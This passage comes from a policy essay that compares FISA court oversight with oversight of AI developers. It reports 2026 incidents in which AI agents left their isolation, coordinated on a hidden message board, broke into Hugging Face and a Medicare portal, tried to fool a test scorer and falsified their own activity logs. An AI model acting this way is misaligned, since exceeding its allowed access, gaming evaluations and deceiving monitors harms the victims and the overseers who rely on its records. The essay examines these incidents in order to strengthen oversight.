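- CAISI found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work.

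OpenAI's own cyber tests, reported in the same document, suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The company lacked definitive evidence that the model had High cyber capability but assumed that it did, as a precaution. It could not measure autonomy well either, yet it treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it might have had to apply the safeguards under its own reading of the framework.

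The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so the alleged breach remains disputed. The case also involves an unpublished interpretation, because outsiders did not know how OpenAI interpreted the clause from April 2025 until the day of the release. OpenAI itself may not have had a settled view until it had to apply the clause to the model.

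Critics could object within days because OpenAI released the model and published a system card, whereas critics of the phone program had waited seven years. But the disputed clause is about internal deployment. If the company had kept GPT-5.3-Codex for its own staff, it could have applied the same interpretation without outsiders learning of it.

### Astra and the rule to halt development

OpenAI faced a stricter rule in the summer of 2026. For models with Critical cyber capability, the 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

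On August 7, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level. The company had already paused some training after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, some Astra training and testing continued under stricter security, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework.

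OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it formally designated the model Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 update of the framework.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that the new rules it described for isolating models, monitoring them and stopping suspicious activity were the standards the framework called for. It could also argue that the duty to halt began only when it had confirmed Astra's capability. But neither post explains how OpenAI interpreted "halt further development" while some of the work continued, so the public knows much more about what the company did than about which reading of its own rule allowed it.

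OpenAI gave a further account in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Each stage of development now requires a safety review, and the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations. The 2025 framework made that group responsible for judging whether safeguards were sufficient. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI loosened the rule or just worded a blog post loosely.

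### What the duties to publish leave hidden

The USA FREEDOM Act addressed secret law by requiring the Director of National Intelligence to review for release every FISA court decision that contains a significant interpretation of the law, and to publish as much of each decision as practicable. As a result, outsiders have far more of the court's reasoning to examine, and critics can quote it rather than only hint at it in Senate speeches.

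The duty still leaves gaps. It covers only court decisions, so a legal memo that the executive branch relies on without asking a judge can remain secret. Officials decide which interpretations are significant and what to black out, and if they withhold an opinion for national security reasons, they can publish a summary instead. The law also doesn't require judges to explain their decisions. If it had existed in 2006, releasing the first phone records order would have revealed little of the court's reasoning, because the court had not written any down.

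Slow declassification is another problem. According to the Brennan Center's list of FISA court opinions and their release dates, the government took less than three weeks to declassify a phone records order from December 2014 but 13 months to release an August 2014 opinion on Section 702. Congress later gave officials 180 days to complete each declassification review, counted from the start of the review.

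SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would expose a change like Anthropic's but not prevent one. The law sets no minimum standard for the justification, so "our competitors will not stop" may be enough. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details, though they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the original for five years. Since the law holds companies to promises they write themselves, it also gives them a reason to promise less.

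The larger gap is that SB 53 requires developers to publish changes to a framework's text, but not changes in how they interpret it. OpenAI did not have to publish a modified framework when it adopted its reading of the Codex clause, because the text stayed the same. The law prohibits misleading statements about compliance but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company can more easily claim that exemption when the text is genuinely ambiguous.

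One remedy, modeled on the USA FREEDOM Act, is to require a developer to publish any significant interpretation of its framework when it first relies on it, even for a model it uses only internally. The developer would still decide which interpretations are significant, as intelligence officials do now, so a regulator would need a way to check those decisions. OpenAI's framework already commits the company to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. With access to those records, California could find out when OpenAI adopted its reading of the Codex clause and whether anyone at the company had objected.

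## Reliance on self-reported violations

Records like those would let California look for breaches itself. The FISA court instead relies on the government to notify it of violations. It received such notices about the FBI's searches for information on Americans for years while the violations continued.

### How the FBI's improper searches came to light

Before the 2024 reforms, an FBI search of Section 702 data had to be reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Staff needed specific facts to support that expectation and had to keep the search reasonably narrow. The standard could allow a search for one person suspected of working for a foreign government, but not a search for everyone in that person's office in the hope of finding something.

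Justice Department lawyers checked compliance by reviewing samples of past searches at FBI field offices. For years they had little evidence to review, because the FBI did not record which searches concerned Americans or make staff write down their reasons. In October 2018 Judge James Boasberg of the FISA court ruled that the FBI's procedures were inadequate. One of his examples was a 2017 search that the bureau had run against its own lawyers' advice, using more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to FBI buildings and systems. The government appealed and lost, and in 2019 it introduced a rule requiring written reasons.

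The violations continued, and in an opinion dated April 21, 2022, Judge Rudolph Contreras called them "persistent and widespread". Headlines reported more than 278,000 improper searches, but press accounts disagree about when they took place. Fox News' *FBI improperly used warrantless search powers 278,000 times* dated them to the year ending in November 2021, while other accounts said 2020 and early 2021. The total counts searches, not people, and a single batch can contain thousands of searches, so the total is a poor guide to how many Americans the FBI looked up or how many improper searches it ran in a typical year.

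The people the FBI searched for included some involved in the January 6 Capitol riot and some arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd. One batch of searches covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst believed that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, which is a legitimate reason to search, but the Justice Department concluded that only eight of the identifiers had strong enough ties to foreign influence to meet the standard.

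ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023) made all this public on May 19, 2023, almost 13 months after Contreras signed the opinion. Someone arrested at a protest in June 2020 would have had no sign for nearly three years that the FBI might have searched for them. The published opinion was heavily redacted and did not say whom the FBI had looked up.

Defenders of the system can point out that government lawyers found these violations and reported them to a judge, without anyone having to leak them. The judge pressed the FBI to change. From 2021, the FBI made staff opt in to searching Section 702 data and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. By the government's count, searches using Americans' identifiers fell from about 3 million in the year ending November 2021 to about 119,000 the following year.

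Critics can reply that the court knew about the pattern in 2018 and kept approving the program. Contreras warned that he might have to limit how many FBI staff could see the data, but he approved the program again. The critics have the stronger case on this point. The audits found violations but did little to deter more until the FBI changed its software and approval rules. Faster notices would not have helped much, because the court was already getting notices and had not imposed strong enough consequences on the FBI. Even a thorough audit covers only what the FBI logs as a query, a limit that came up again in a 2026 ruling on search filters.

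### The Carter Page applications

When the FBI applies for an individual surveillance order, it selects the facts the judge sees. In October 2016 it applied to monitor Carter Page, a former foreign policy adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, as a suspected Russian agent. Four different judges approved the first application and its three renewals.

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. For example, the CIA had told the FBI that Page had been an approved CIA contact until 2013 and that he had told the agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI presented his Russian contacts to the court as suspicious and omitted his relationship with the CIA. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an e-mail to say that Page had not been a CIA source.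 The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI an account that undercut those reports, but the bureau renewed the surveillance twice more without telling the court about that account. The government later conceded that the last two orders lacked a sufficient basis. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias drove the decision to seek the surveillance, though he did not get satisfactory explanations for the errors.

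To check accuracy, the FBI already required agents to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement in an application. That file can expose unsupported statements, but not facts that the agent left out. Horowitz's staff then examined 29 other applications. The FBI couldn't find files for four of them, and the other 25 all had apparent errors or unsupported statements. The Justice Department responded that only two errors across the 29 were material and that neither invalidated an order, so the Page applications may have been unusually bad.

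Horowitz found the omissions because his office could read the FBI's internal records and question its staff, while the judges had only the applications. But his report came more than three years after the first order, and he examined the case because it had become a national controversy. Few people learn that they were under surveillance, so their cases rarely get that kind of attention.

### The 2026 agent breaches

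In 2026, AI companies faced similar choices about what to report when their agents broke into outside systems. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little supervision. All dates below are in 2026, and a dash marks a missing date.

| Case | Breach | Company knew | Company told those affected | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
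| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 23 |
| Anthropic and three organizations | From April | — | — | July 30 |
| Google | — | — | — | After a press report, which Google confirmed |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026). The Next Web's "OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought" adds that Meta disclosed a similar breakout in the same period.

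Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems. It told law enforcement and published a notice on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity by its agents, and on July 20 they found stolen credentials that matched the ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

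OpenAI was quick once it made the connection, but its incident report also describes earlier warnings:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden access to the Internet.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software server. They took it offline and added restrictions, and testing resumed on July 7.

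OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. As with the NSA's alert list, nobody had put together what different parts of the organization knew.

The Medicare breach took much longer to surface because the victim never noticed it. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers national health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The company discovered the breach while reviewing old agent activity after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had documented it by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI notified Services Australia four weeks later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported OpenAI's explanation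 that it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

The government lost time too. OpenAI had written to a public mailbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia took five days to confirm the vulnerability, and the prime minister's office heard about it on the ninth day. An agency official also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The public found out when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke about the breach in New York on September 23.

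A week earlier, OpenAI had published six other cases and a new framework for reporting misbehavior by its models. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", which would account for the Medicare case not being among the six. There are good reasons not to publicize a vulnerability before the victim has fixed it, but they do not justify waiting to tell the victim.

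At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and said the company had learned to share even partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's e-mail, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

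AI overseers have one advantage over the FISA court because a company can notice that someone has broken into its servers, whereas an American cannot detect an FBI search of data the government already holds. But that advantage disappears when the victim has weak monitoring or the agent's misconduct stays inside the developer.

### METR's investigation

A weakness of the table is that the dates on which OpenAI "knew" come from OpenAI itself. However, the company let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at its offices investigating part of the Hugging Face attack. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

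OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were working on a cybersecurity test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, not to steal the answers.

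The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own activity. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed contained false entries that agents had inserted. The entries it found were all small experiments that were easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An AI agent's log is therefore less reliable than an FBI search log, unless the agent cannot alter it.

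METR's account is far more informative than a developer's summary would have been, but OpenAI controlled much of the process. OpenAI limited the period METR could examine to June 26 to July 13, which excluded the message boards in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also did not cover how well OpenAI responded. METR had to request data and could not retrieve it directly, and it could not run the internal model that drove most of the attack. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report except a general account of the scope and terms. METR said OpenAI had left out nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted an omission.

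METR took no payment for the work but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. It acknowledged that needing good relations with companies, and not wanting to discourage them from inviting investigators, had affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions, so the admission is evidence of pressure toward capture but not evidence that METR softened any finding.

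The most useful precedent is how METR checked the evidence OpenAI gave it. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a much larger one. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the message board, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. With two records of the same events, an investigator can use one to find gaps in the other without simply trusting the company that supplied both.

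### Deadlines for incident reports

None of the July breaches triggered SB 53, California's incident-reporting law, The Next Web reported. At a hearing on August 10, a state emergency services official said the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold" under the law, according to Mission Local. The law covers serious harms such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialize. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that it also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls, although the statute requires the deception to show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

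The official may well have been right about the threshold. But he spoke 16 days before METR published its findings about falsified transcripts, which are relevant to the deception category. A state that relies on the company for facts may have trouble judging whether the company had to report them.

The deadlines vary. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The EU code of practice gives developers five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, counted from when they learn that their model was involved.

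The Medicare case shows how little these deadlines can do about late discovery. Of the 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's e-mail, 55 passed before August 12, the date by which OpenAI had documented the breach. A 15-day deadline running from August 12 would have brought the report forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by nearly four weeks, but neither would have affected the first 55 days. A report under SB 53 would also have gone to a California state office, not to Australia, so a law would need a separate duty to notify victims.

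In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have met all of these deadlines, because it informed the victim on the day it made the connection. A broader definition of an incident could have mattered more. If OpenAI had been required to report the administrator-level compromise it discovered on July 5, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face's systems began. Under a 15-day deadline, OpenAI could have waited until July 20. Even with the 72-hour deadline, the regulator would have had to understand the report and act on it within the three days before the attack.

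California is considering a broader definition. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September how to expand incident reports to include losses of control such as these. The resulting proposals, announced on November 18, would make that change. The state would receive more reports but would still depend on developers to discover the incidents and decide whether they qualify.

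### Internal audits and access to logs

An internal audit can address the late discovery of violations. OpenAI's retrospective review found the Medicare breach, which neither Services Australia nor any regulator had found. The company says it is using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data, going back to agent activity from November 2025. It puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day, which few regulators could afford.

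But OpenAI decides what to look for in the review and which findings to share outside the company. Its audit also began only after the Hugging Face attack. The Justice Department lawyers who audited the FBI at least worked outside the bureau, although it is part of the same department. An AI company could get some of that separation by having its auditors report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check.

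Reviews that rely on AI models can also be unreliable. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze transcripts. METR found that Sol made mistakes and often accepted the other agents' view of what they were doing, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. OpenAI's review may have the same problems if it relies on similar models, so human reviewers should check a random sample of the cases that the models dismiss as harmless.

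Overseers depend on a developer's reports unless they have access that the developer cannot control. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. These researchers would be able to run the models and study their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

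Such investigations would still start only after someone had noticed an incident. An overseer that could obtain logs from weeks with no reported incident might have found the agents' message board in May. The overseer would also need the right to publish its conclusions without the developer's approval.

California's November proposals include independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state may still have to rely on developers' accounts, depending on what the verifiers can inspect. A verifier who reads documents the developer selected is in much the same position as the judges who read the Carter Page applications.

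Even a verifier with full access would rely on the developer's systems to record events. The remedy is to store a second copy of the logs where neither the agents nor the teams running them can change it, and to compare the two copies regularly.

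## What published statistics leave out

Comparing two copies of a log can reveal altered entries but not events the system never recorded. According to press reports, a FISA court judge objected on March 17, 2026, to tools that let analysts find Americans' messages without logging a query. Eight days later, a government fact sheet gave the FBI's compliance rate on searches for Americans as 98.9 percent.

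### The March 2026 ruling

The tools filter search results. An analyst who searches Section 702 data for a foreign target's e-mail address may get thousands of messages between the target and many other people. A filter narrows these to messages with one correspondent, who may be an American. If an FBI analyst had searched for that American by name, the 2024 rules on justification, approval and auditing would have applied. With the filter, the analyst could reach the same messages without following those rules.

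The government has not published the opinion, so most of what is known about it comes from journalists. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarizes the main reports. The New York Times reported that the court treated narrowing results to one American's messages as a search for that person and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. WIRED reported that the court objected to the missing approvals, justifications and records but still authorized another year of collection. The Times later reported that the Justice Department was appealing, and no outcome is public. Some of this reporting has an official basis. The American Prospect noted that the Times had obtained unclassified talking points that the administration sent to members of Congress.

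Lawmakers who have read the opinion can say little about it. Senator Ron Wyden told colleagues in April that the court had found "major compliance problems". After reading the opinion, Thomas Massie, a House Republican, wrote that it raised serious concerns about the FBI, according to The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability to Use Notorious Spy*.

PCLOB's staff report, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), describes an earlier filter in more detail. One of the FBI's main systems had included a "participants filter" since 2014. It offered a drop-down list of people in contact with a target and showed how often each appeared in the results. The Justice Department noticed the filter while reviewing an FBI field office in August 2024 and decided in February 2025 that each use was a separate query. The FBI turned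 the filter off that month, rebuilt it to log each use, and turned it back on later in 2025.

PCLOB's staff published their report 16 days after the March 2026 ruling but assessed the procedures the court approved in 2025. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), which relies on press accounts, argues that the new ruling concerns a different but similar FBI filter, along with tools at the NSA and CIA.

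PCLOB's staff thought the participants filter had probably posed little risk to privacy, because it almost always showed messages that the analyst's first search had already returned. That is a reasonable point about access, but it overlooks that stricter rules apply when the FBI decides to look for a particular American. An analyst could search for a foreigner, which normally needs no prior approval, and then use the filter to look for an American without giving a reason. The Justice Department estimated that most filter searches, "but not necessarily all", would have met the legal standard if the original search had. It found no evidence of improper filter searches, but the filter had not been set up to record each use.

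### The missed deadline

The Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General had 180 days, until September 13, to declassify the opinion or publish a summary of its legal conclusions, but did neither. ODNI (2025) had released the previous year's opinion, with redactions, 178 days after the court issued it.

Senators pressed for the opinion repeatedly during the delay. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for the opinion by mid-May, and in July Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, told senators that he expected to release it before the deadline. On October 26, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded its release and an explanation by November 6. EPIC, a privacy group, sued ODNI on November 24 to obtain the opinion. It was still unpublished on December 4, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

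The senators suspect that the administration wanted Congress to renew Section 702 without knowing about the ruling. The timing is consistent with that but does not prove a motive, and Massie's post shows that members could read the opinion in classified form. The public could not read it, and WIRED found that none of the seven fact sheets the government issued in March mentioned the court's findings, so a reader who saw the 98.9 percent figure had no official document to compare it with.

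Requests for the underlying records have produced little. *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (Eddington, 2026) describes a Cato Institute lawsuit for records of FBI violations. In April, after a judge set a deadline for processing 28 pages, the government released 14 heavily redacted pages and withheld the other 14.

### What the FBI's figures count

ODNI's yearly transparency reports are the main public record of searches for Americans. The FBI's total fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. It then rose 34 percent to 7,413 in 2025, which ODNI described as a slight increase.

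These totals count distinct search terms, so an analyst who looks up the same phone number 50 times adds one to the total. This is why published figures for the same year can differ so much. The Western Journal, citing ODNI, reported more than 200,000 searches for 2022, while the figure of 119,383 leaves out repeats.

The counting method also varies between agencies and types of search. The FBI's total includes searches of metadata, such as who contacted whom, but the NSA's covers only searches of message contents. The FBI's separate count of searches for evidence of a crime does include repeats, so some of its rise from 114 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025 may be the same terms searched again. The count doesn't show why it rose. The FBI told PCLOB that it had to find more material for defendants in 2025, while Elizabeth Goitein told The American Prospect that she suspected misuse.

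The Brennan Center's argument that the missing filter searches make the reported decline in 2024 unreliable is only partly convincing. The participants filter dates from 2014, so earlier totals also left out those searches. They could account for a 90 percent fall between 2023 and 2024 only if analysts had begun using the filter much more. Analysts had some reason to, because the new rules made ordinary searches slower and exposed staff to discipline for mistakes. The Justice Department also heard anecdotes about FBI staff reading through Section 702 data by hand to avoid running queries. But nobody can reconstruct how often analysts used the filter, so we can't tell how much of the decline was real.

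Because the rebuilt filter logs each use, the 2025 total can include a kind of search that was missing from the 2024 total. Without a separate count of filter searches, readers cannot tell whether the total rose in 2025 because the FBI looked for more Americans or just because it recorded more of its searches.

The compliance rates have the same weakness. The Justice Department's inspector general reported that 98.6 percent of FBI queries about Americans complied with the rules in the year to April 2025. That figure comes from an audit of every such query "identified by FBI". For about ten of those twelve months, the participants filter did not log its searches, so the auditors could not include them. The inspector general also found the FBI's internal auditing office understaffed and could not conclude that the bureau's problems were "entirely in the past".

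*Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) recounts that FBI Director Kash Patel went further, telling Congress that queries were over 99 percent compliant "per the FISA Court itself". The court did cite a rate of 99.1 percent in March 2025, but that rate came from Justice Department reviews of 17 field divisions, included searches for foreigners, and measured only whether a search met the basic legal standard. The same opinion described the participants filter, whose use was not logged.

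Counting rules sometimes make the FBI look worse. If two phone numbers in a batch of 50 fail the standard, auditors count all 50 searches as noncompliant. Between December 2023 and May 2024, the FBI's overall error rate was 5.29 percent, but it would have been 1.61 percent without the errors of one analyst who had misunderstood the rules. A reader who saw only the two rates might conclude that many more analysts were breaking the rules.

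### An invented example

Suppose an agency logs 1,000 searches for Americans in a year, and auditors find that 14 had no good reason. Its compliance rate for the logged searches is 98.6 percent. Suppose its analysts also used an unlogged filter 500 times to pick out an American's messages, always without the required approval and 100 times without a good reason. These numbers are invented because the real number of filter searches is unknown.

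| What the agency counts | Searches | Violations | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged searches only | 1,000 | 14 | 98.6% |
| All searches, if only a bad reason is a violation | 1,500 | 114 | 92.4% |
| All searches, if a missing approval is also a violation | 1,500 | 514 | 65.7% |

The analysts did the same things in all three rows. The lowest rate counts missing paperwork as a violation. An agency might consider that harsh, but the FBI's published rate also covers procedural requirements. Leaving searches out of the count does not always hide bad behavior. If there had been a good reason for every filter search in the example, the rate in the second row would have been 99.1 percent, slightly higher than the published one.

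The trend can also mislead. If the agency logged 1,400 searches the year before, when it had no filter, its published total fell by 29 percent while the true number rose by 7 percent.

### System cards and company transparency reports

AI developers publish similar figures in their system cards, and they usually decide what counts as one test, how many attempts the model gets and which results to leave out. When OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported that the model had solved 54.6 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. It had left out 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions would not run on its systems. OpenAI disclosed this and said the score would be 52.1 percent if the missing problems counted as failures. Without that figure, readers could not have known that the exclusion made little difference.

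Safety results are harder to check. Suppose a system card reports that a model tried to deceive its users in 0.1 percent of test conversations. That rate depends on which conversations the developer chose and what it counted as deception. The rate may also leave out what the model did inside the company before release. Outsiders can repeat a public test on the released model, but they usually cannot repeat a private test on an earlier version of the model or a version without safeguards. Government testers and invited evaluators can check some of these results if the developer gives them access.

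Some developers also publish regular reports on misuse. Anthropic, for example, reports how many accounts it has banned. The company decides what deserves a ban, and one person with ten accounts may add ten to the total. The total also leaves out misuse that the company never detects. A higher number could mean more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy, and outsiders cannot tell which without access to private user data.

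### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, such as the data and computing power used for training. Academic researchers, rather than the companies, define the indicators and publish them with the scores, so a critic can dispute an individual point. Because the index measures disclosure, a high score does not show that a model is safe or that everything the company disclosed is true.

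The average score fell from 58 to about 40 in the 2025 edition, which also introduced new indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Some of the fall may therefore come from the new indicators and companies. The new companies cannot explain all of it, because Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, though the new indicators may have contributed to that drop. Scoring the returning companies' 2025 disclosures on the old indicators as well would separate these effects.

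### California's incident summaries

From January 1, 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The law defines "critical safety incident", but developers apply the definition first when they decide what to report. The office may also review reports from the public, which could catch some incidents that developers miss or leave out.

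The definition excludes many events that readers would probably expect such a report to include. As described earlier, none of the July 2026 breaches met the law's threshold. The category for models that deceive their developers also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. California could therefore report zero critical safety incidents for 2026, even though OpenAI alone notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents. That count would be correct under the law, but readers could learn very little from it about how often agents had escaped control.

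Outsiders will also have trouble checking the summaries. The law exempts incident reports from California's public records rules and lets the office withhold information that would compromise trade secrets or security. Anonymity may encourage developers to report, but a victim might not be able to tell whether the total includes its case. If California broadens the definition of an incident, as state agencies proposed in November, the total may jump in the new rule's first year even if models behave no worse.

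### How to make the numbers informative

Publishers should define the unit they count precisely enough that an outsider could classify a new case. Goitein wants Congress to define a query as any search for Americans' information, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". That definition would cover filters but might still leave out an analyst who reads messages one by one. California could publish examples of events that fall just above and just below its threshold, with identifying details removed.

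When a method changes, the publisher should announce it beside the new figure and, if possible, calculate the figure for at least one year using both methods. ODNI could list searches made with the rebuilt filter separately in the 2025 total. California could count incidents under both the old and the new definition for the first year after a change.

Auditors also need to examine what the total excludes. The Justice Department discovered the participants filter during a field office review, and an audit limited to logged queries would have missed it. An auditor could list every tool that can display Section 702 data, watch analysts use each one and check which actions leave a record. At an AI company, an auditor could randomly sample the incidents that staff decided not to report and check each against the legal definition. California could then publish the number of reports received, the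 number that met the threshold and the auditor's estimate of how many qualifying incidents developers had not reported.

Some gaps cannot be filled afterward. Nobody recorded the 2024 filter searches, so ODNI cannot add them to the FBI's total, but it can mark the figure of 5,518 as incomplete wherever it appears.

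## Classified government testing of unreleased models

Overseers of secret work usually need a security clearance to check what an official figure leaves out. The clearance also limits whom they can ask about the secret material they see, so they may know a great deal about it and still be unable to judge it.

### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On July 17, 2003, NSA director Michael Hayden briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on President Bush's warrantless surveillance program. CBS News reported that Rockefeller was one of a small group of congressional leaders who received briefings. According to Talking Points Memo, he could not discuss the program with his staff or with other senators on his committee.

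He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. He explained that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program (Media Matters, 2006). The EFF quotes the journalist James Risen, who found no evidence that Cheney replied.

Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after the press had revealed the program. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, who had taken part in the same discussion, said he was "puzzled" by the letter. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Roberts disputed Rockefeller's claim to have had deep concerns. Roberts also denied that Rockefeller had been powerless.

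Rockefeller's letter is good evidence that he was concerned, since he put his objections in writing on the day of the briefing. Roberts had a better case about what a senator could do, because Ron Wyden later warned the Senate about Section 215 without revealing the secret. Congress extended the law anyway. In a statement that Progress Pond reproduced, Rockefeller also complained that the administration never gave the briefed members a chance to approve or disapprove the program.

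### Which effects of clearance have evidence behind them

Security clearance could weaken scrutiny by cutting overseers off from outside advice or by making them depend on the agency for access, since they may hold back for fear of losing it. They may also share the careers and outlook of the people they oversee.

The lack of outside advice is the best-documented problem. Rockefeller objected to it at the time, and emptywheel's *Jane Harman v Jello Jay Compare and Contrast* (2008) notes that Jane Harman, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had the same difficulty. There is also strong evidence that overseers depended on the agency. For example, the FISA court long accepted the NSA's false description of the alert list.

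The evidence about fear of losing access is weaker. METR admitted that such concerns had affected its judgment calls, but it is a private group that works by invitation. The Senate Intelligence Committee doesn't need an invitation, although the White House can limit how many members it briefs and how much it tells them.

The idea that shared careers soften scrutiny has the weakest support. Goitein's objection to choosing amici from former government lawyers is reasonable, but it is based on their backgrounds. Evidence that they raise fewer or milder objections than outsiders in similar cases would be stronger support.

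### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for testing models before release. President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defenses.

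The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Because the threshold is classified, a developer may have to ask the government whether its own model is covered. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU AI Act's public criteria for sorting AI systems by risk.

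A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Under the order, the period ends when the partners get the model, although press accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release. The partners' early access is supposed to help protect critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer, and the order does not limit how long.

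The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not address a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It expressly imposes no mandatory licensing and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. It also does not require the NSA to report results to Congress or the public, or specify what officials may do if a model proves dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

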